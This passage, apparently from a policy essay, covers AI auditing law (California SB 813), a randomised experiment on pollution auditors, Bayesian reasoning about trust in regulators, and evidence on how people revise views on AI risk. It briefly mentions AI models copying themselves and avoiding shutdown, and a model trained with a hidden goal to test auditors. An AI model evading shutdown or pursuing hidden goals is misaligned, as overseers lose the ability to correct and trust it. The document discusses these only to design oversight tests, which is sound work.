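Business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but they trusted different institutions. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and worried that the certifiers would exclude industry. Consumer Attorneys of California wanted judges and juries to keep deciding whether a company had been careful enough. McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim could challenge that presumption with evidence.

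By July 2026 the bill had changed again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards for AI auditors. The governor would have appointed five members, and the advocacy group Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of them so that no branch of government had too much influence. McNerney agreed, but the final bill has no commission.

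Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also decide how to suspend IVOs that mislead it or have conflicts of interest. A related measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

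The new law is much weaker than the market Hadfield and Clark proposed, because no company has to hire an IVO. An audit also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Under the law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm, so courts still make the final decision. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

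SB 813 lets companies pay the IVOs that assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule prevents an obvious bribe, but a company that dislikes an honest assessment can still hire a different IVO next time.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on who should choose and pay auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants over two years. The state required each plant to hire an auditor to measure its pollution and report to the regulator.

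The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

In each of two regions, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four changes:

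- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading that met the pollution standard. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

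Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by describing its staff's integrity. Somebody can trust the staff and still want a different way of choosing and paying them.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one achieved. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

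The closest AI equivalent would be a system in which a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from mandatory fees on all developers. Anthropic moved partway towards this in its June 2026 framework, which suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies choose who checks them under Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the FRONTIER Act and SB 813's IVO system, as they did under the old system in Gujarat.

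Repeating a measurement is harder with AI than with pollution. A second team could check whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with a cyberattack. But without a settled test for whether a model might escape human control, paying evaluators for accuracy on that question would be risky, because they might learn to agree with whoever checked them.

The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because Gujarat's regulator imposed its harshest penalties on those that far exceeded the standard. Private auditors worked better under the new system, but they still needed a public agency to penalize violations.

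### The trust each scheme still requires

The objections in the table include some that critics have made and others that follow from the outlooks described earlier.

| Scheme | Who sets the level of caution | Which institutions one must still trust | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developers, who compare the cost of precautions with likely damages | Courts, to trace harm to its cause and collect the money | People with a national-security outlook, because foreign developers may ignore the courts; safety advocates who fear a catastrophe without a warning |
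| Punitive damages for near misses | Developers, based on what they expect juries to award | Courts, to estimate disasters that didn't happen | Companies and libertarians who fear huge, unpredictable awards |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Insurers, to price rare risks and have enough money to pay; courts, to enforce liability; officials, to set the amount of cover | Libertarians who see it as a licence under another name; small developers who can't buy cover |
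| A pool with limited liability | A safety regulator, with some pressure from insurers and other companies in the pool | The safety regulator, to prevent accidents; Congress, to help victims above the limit | Progressives and libertarians who oppose subsidies for large companies |
| A regulatory market | Government sets the required results, and private regulators choose the methods | The licensing agency, to detect and close lenient regulators | Progressives who oppose giving public powers to private bodies; libertarians who expect companies to capture the licensing agency |
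| Voluntary verification under SB 813 | Developers, who decide whether to hire an IVO | The state agency, to designate honest IVOs; courts, to judge how much an audit proves | Safety advocates and progressives who want compulsory checks |

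## Whether evidence about institutions changes minds

Each of these compromises still requires people to trust some institution, and supporters of each hope that a good record will win over doubters. Probability theory describes fairly exactly how much a record should change someone's mind. Psychologists have found reasons to expect people to change their minds less than that, though they have mostly studied climate change and gun control rather than AI.

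### How two people should respond to the same event

Ben gives the regulator a 20% chance of being competent, or odds of 1:4. Suppose Ana has grown more confident and gives it 80%, or 4:1. The regulator then catches a dangerous model before its release. Both think a competent regulator is twice as likely as an incompetent one to do this. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should double their odds. Ana moves to 8:1, or about 89%, and Ben moves to 1:2, or about 33%.

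They still disagree, but neither is being stubborn. A second success of the same kind would raise Ben's estimate of the chance of a good regulator to 50%. In the earlier model with a 10% risk, licensing was worth having if that chance was above about 43%, so two clear successes should be enough to change his position.

Few events are that informative. If the good and bad regulators differed as much as the two private regulators in the earlier example, five years without a catastrophe should raise Ben's estimate only from 20% to about 21%.

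The same event can also drive them apart. Suppose the regulator refuses a licence to a small new company. Ana thinks a competent regulator is twice as likely to do this, because new companies often have weak safety teams. Ben thinks an incompetent or captured regulator is twice as likely to do it, because the refusal protects the big companies. Ana's confidence that the regulator is competent rises to about 89%, and Ben's falls to about 11%. The gap between them grows from 60 percentage points to 78, although both applied the rule correctly. More refusals would widen it further unless they first agreed on what a refusal indicates.

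### When people dislike the remedy

The calculation assumes that people judge the danger separately from the remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay found signs that they don't. Campbell explains in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". In one of the pair's four studies, people read a scientific estimate of future warming and a proposed remedy. According to IFLScience, only 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate when the remedy was a tax or regulation, but 55% did when it was new technology promoted through the free market. Another study found a similar effect on the left, with supporters of gun control sceptical about crime.

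If this happens with AI, Ben's low opinion of regulators could also lower his estimate of the danger. It would also make it harder to interpret Bullock and colleagues' finding that perceived risk predicts support for slowing AI, since some people may see little risk partly because they dislike the restrictions. Similarly, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for the climate policies they tested, but they couldn't rule out that opposition to the policies had weakened the belief.

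Larger studies give reason to expect smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages increased belief in climate change, but the most effective raised it by only about 3 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. That same message also reduced donations to environmental causes by about 4 points. The study was not an exact repeat of the 2014 experiment, but its results make a 33-point difference look too large to rely on.

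*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) looked for motivated reasoning among 4,000 American adults, and the results went against its hypotheses. But research summarised by Climate Advocacy Lab suggests that free-market policies may help persuade conservatives. The average message in that research changed the mind of about one person in 43.

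### Whom people accept as an expert

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed a theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their own social group. In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and two colleagues showed 1,500 American adults a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 86% called him a trustworthy expert on climate change when he thought the risk was low, but only 23% did when he thought it was high. Among people who favoured equality and community, the figures were 47% and 88%. If people respond to AI in a similar way, they might judge an outside evaluator's competence by whether its conclusions fit their values.

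Kahan's best-known result is that skill with numbers can make politically motivated reasoning worse. He and his colleagues gave 1,111 people a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying guns. On the gun question, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points. But in 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

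Critics also point out that experiments like these often can't separate the effects of motives from those of earlier beliefs. People who already have good evidence that a risk is low have a reason to doubt a scientist who calls it high, whatever their own social group thinks. Ana and Ben's views moved apart over the refused licence in this way, without any group loyalty.

A 2015 experiment by Kahan's team supports solution aversion more directly. Among 3,000 people in the United States and England, those who first read about geoengineering (technology that would cool the planet) disagreed less along cultural lines about a climate study than those who first read about stricter pollution limits.

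### Evidence that a policy works

*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* combines experiments on health, the environment and gun crime, and finds that people support a policy more after seeing evidence that it works. Evidence that a policy fails seems to lower support, but that result is less certain. After the reviewers removed the studies most likely to be biased, three results with 1,198 participants remained, and chance could explain the small drop in support.

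According to *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, evidence that a policy works raised acceptance of it by only three to five percentage points in earlier experiments. Yet people's belief about whether a policy works was the strongest predictor of whether they accepted it. One explanation is that most participants still thought the policy would fail after reading the evidence. Another is that people who like a policy for other reasons come to believe it works.

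None of these experiments was about AI, and no published experiment appears to have varied the remedy for AI risk and then measured belief in the risk. The effects might be weaker than for climate change, since opinions about AI are less tied to party. In Verasight's June poll, for example, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally supportive of outside reviews. But the effects could grow if AI regulation becomes a party issue. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the remedy affects belief in the risk. They could give everyone the same description of a dangerous model, tell half of them that the remedy is a federal licence and the other half that it is private testing, and ask how likely they think the danger is.

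### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The best evidence on how informed people revise their views about AI comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It reports on an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 and released the results in March 2024.

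For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

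By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three cited the political response to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about likely regulation in Europe and America. News about institutions therefore persuaded some people, but it showed that governments were paying attention, not that they were doing the job well.

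The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The table shows the median forecasts on the main policy questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens | Worried group's risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
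| The US adopts at least 4 of 12 listed AI policies (ten-minute forecast) | 65% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of the same 12 policies (one-hour forecast) | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The sceptics' median estimate of the risk stayed between 0.09% and 0.14% whatever happened. A pause mattered a great deal to the worried group, but compulsory testing didn't matter at all, perhaps because a law requiring tests doesn't guarantee good ones. Nearly all these questions were about whether governments would act. Only the question about the international body also covered competence, because it required a panel from AI safety organisations to agree that the body's leaders understood the danger.

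There are reasons to doubt these answers. On Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, the ten-minute version of the question about the 12 policies would widen the typical disagreement by about 7%, while the one-hour version would hardly change it. A new law might also be a sign that AI had become more dangerous, so a forecaster could approve of the law and still raise their estimate. Worried participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, even though a few had just lowered theirs because of politics. People may not know their own cruxes well, which is a problem for any test that relies on asking them.

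The best question for reducing disagreement between the sides was a technical one about whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even that narrowing depends on some trust in the evaluator.

Trust in experts mattered more on another question, which asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own risk estimates. If they did, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Each group would learn more from people who reasoned as it did. One worried participant at 30% would drop to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Both groups thought such a change unlikely, so the gap between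 them would probably widen.

Like the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, the project grouped people by their views of the risk, so it can't show whether trust determines their positions on regulation. But the sceptics tended to expect society to respond well to early signs of danger, so part of the disagreement about risk was about institutions.

### Why people say they changed their position

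Public changes of position also provide evidence. The table sorts eight prominent ones from 2023 to 2026 by the main reason the person or company gave.

| Stated reason | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Left Google to warn about AI, having decided that AI smarter than people was much closer than he had thought |
| New capabilities | Dario Amodei, 2026 | Moved from disclosure laws to binding rules |
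| How an institution performed | Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, 2024 | Went from cautious optimism about OpenAI's self-governance to a call for regulation |
| How an institution performed | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly |
| A different proposal | Anthropic, 2024 | Opposed SB 1047, then decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
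| A different proposal | Gavin Newsom, 2024–25 | Vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53 |
| Competition | Sam Altman, 2023–25 | Proposed a licence, then warned that required approval would damage America's lead |
| Competition | Anthropic, 2026 | Dropped its general promise to pause training if safety fell behind |

Pew found that Democrats and Republicans swapped places in their confidence about federal regulation. A change of government is the obvious explanation, yet nobody in the table gave it as the reason. People may be reluctant to say that they trust an agency less because the other party now runs it.

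The people who cited an institution's performance had all worked inside OpenAI or sat on its board, and all of them lost trust. No prominent critic came to support an AI regulator because it had done well. Yudkowsky comes closest, since he found some politicians more sensible than he had expected, but he already wanted an international ban. No one in the table gave the record of the FDA or the nuclear regulator as the reason for changing sides, although both camps often cite those records.

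This suggests that people respond more to failures they see for themselves than to the history of other agencies. The evidence is weak, because it comes from eight cases, only two of which are about an institution's performance. All eight attracted attention, and half involve an AI company or its chief executive, who may have had commercial reasons that they didn't give. There has also been little chance for good performance to win people over, because the United States has no federal agency that licenses frontier models.

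### Tests to agree on in advance

Ana and Ben could keep their views from diverging by agreeing what a result would mean before they saw it. They could start by testing an evaluator's competence with planted faults. An independent team would hide dangerous abilities or goals in some models, mix those models with clean ones and give the evaluator the whole set. The clean models are necessary to reveal false alarms, because an evaluator that flagged every model would find every fault.

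Suppose Ana and Ben test an evaluator on ten planted faults, and agree that a good evaluator would find 80% of them and a poor one 40%, with few false alarms from either. Finding eight is about 28 times as likely for a good evaluator as for a poor one, so that result should raise Ben's probability that the evaluator is good from 20% to about 88%. If it finds only five, Ana's probability should fall from 80% to about 35%. The test would therefore give them much stronger evidence than five years without a catastrophe.

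Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find the goal. Three succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model than the others. A public version should give evaluators only the access they have in their normal work. Such a test still couldn't show that evaluators would find a natural fault nobody had thought to plant.

Ben also expects a captured agency to keep newcomers waiting, which decision times would test. He could predict that newcomers will wait at least twice as long as established companies for a decision on similar models, while Ana would predict little difference. The agency would have to publish the dates of each application and decision, along with the size of the company. The Commerce Department could begin with its export licences for AI chips, since it already makes those decisions. An agency can decide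 quickly by approving everything, so it should also be tested with some planted faults.

Neither test would show whether officials abuse their power. To find out, Ana and Ben could count how often courts overturn orders against AI companies, and check whether companies that criticise the government receive more orders. These cases would be rare, and a court that defers to the president might uphold an abusive order.

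To test self-governance, an outside group could keep a dated list of company promises and check each one against what the company later did. It should give most weight to promises that became hard to keep, because even a careless company will keep an easy one. The White House Accord is a simple place to start, since its signatories must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Meeting that deadline would be weak evidence of good faith, but missing it would be a bad sign. A promise to delay a profitable model would be a much better test. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on whether a company breaks a promise if it rewrites the promise first, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

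Somebody also has to judge the unclear cases. Rosenberg and colleagues planned a panel of experienced forecasters for their one-hour question about American AI policy, with the worried group and the sceptics each recommending the same number. Ana and Ben could choose their judges the same way, before the first result comes in.
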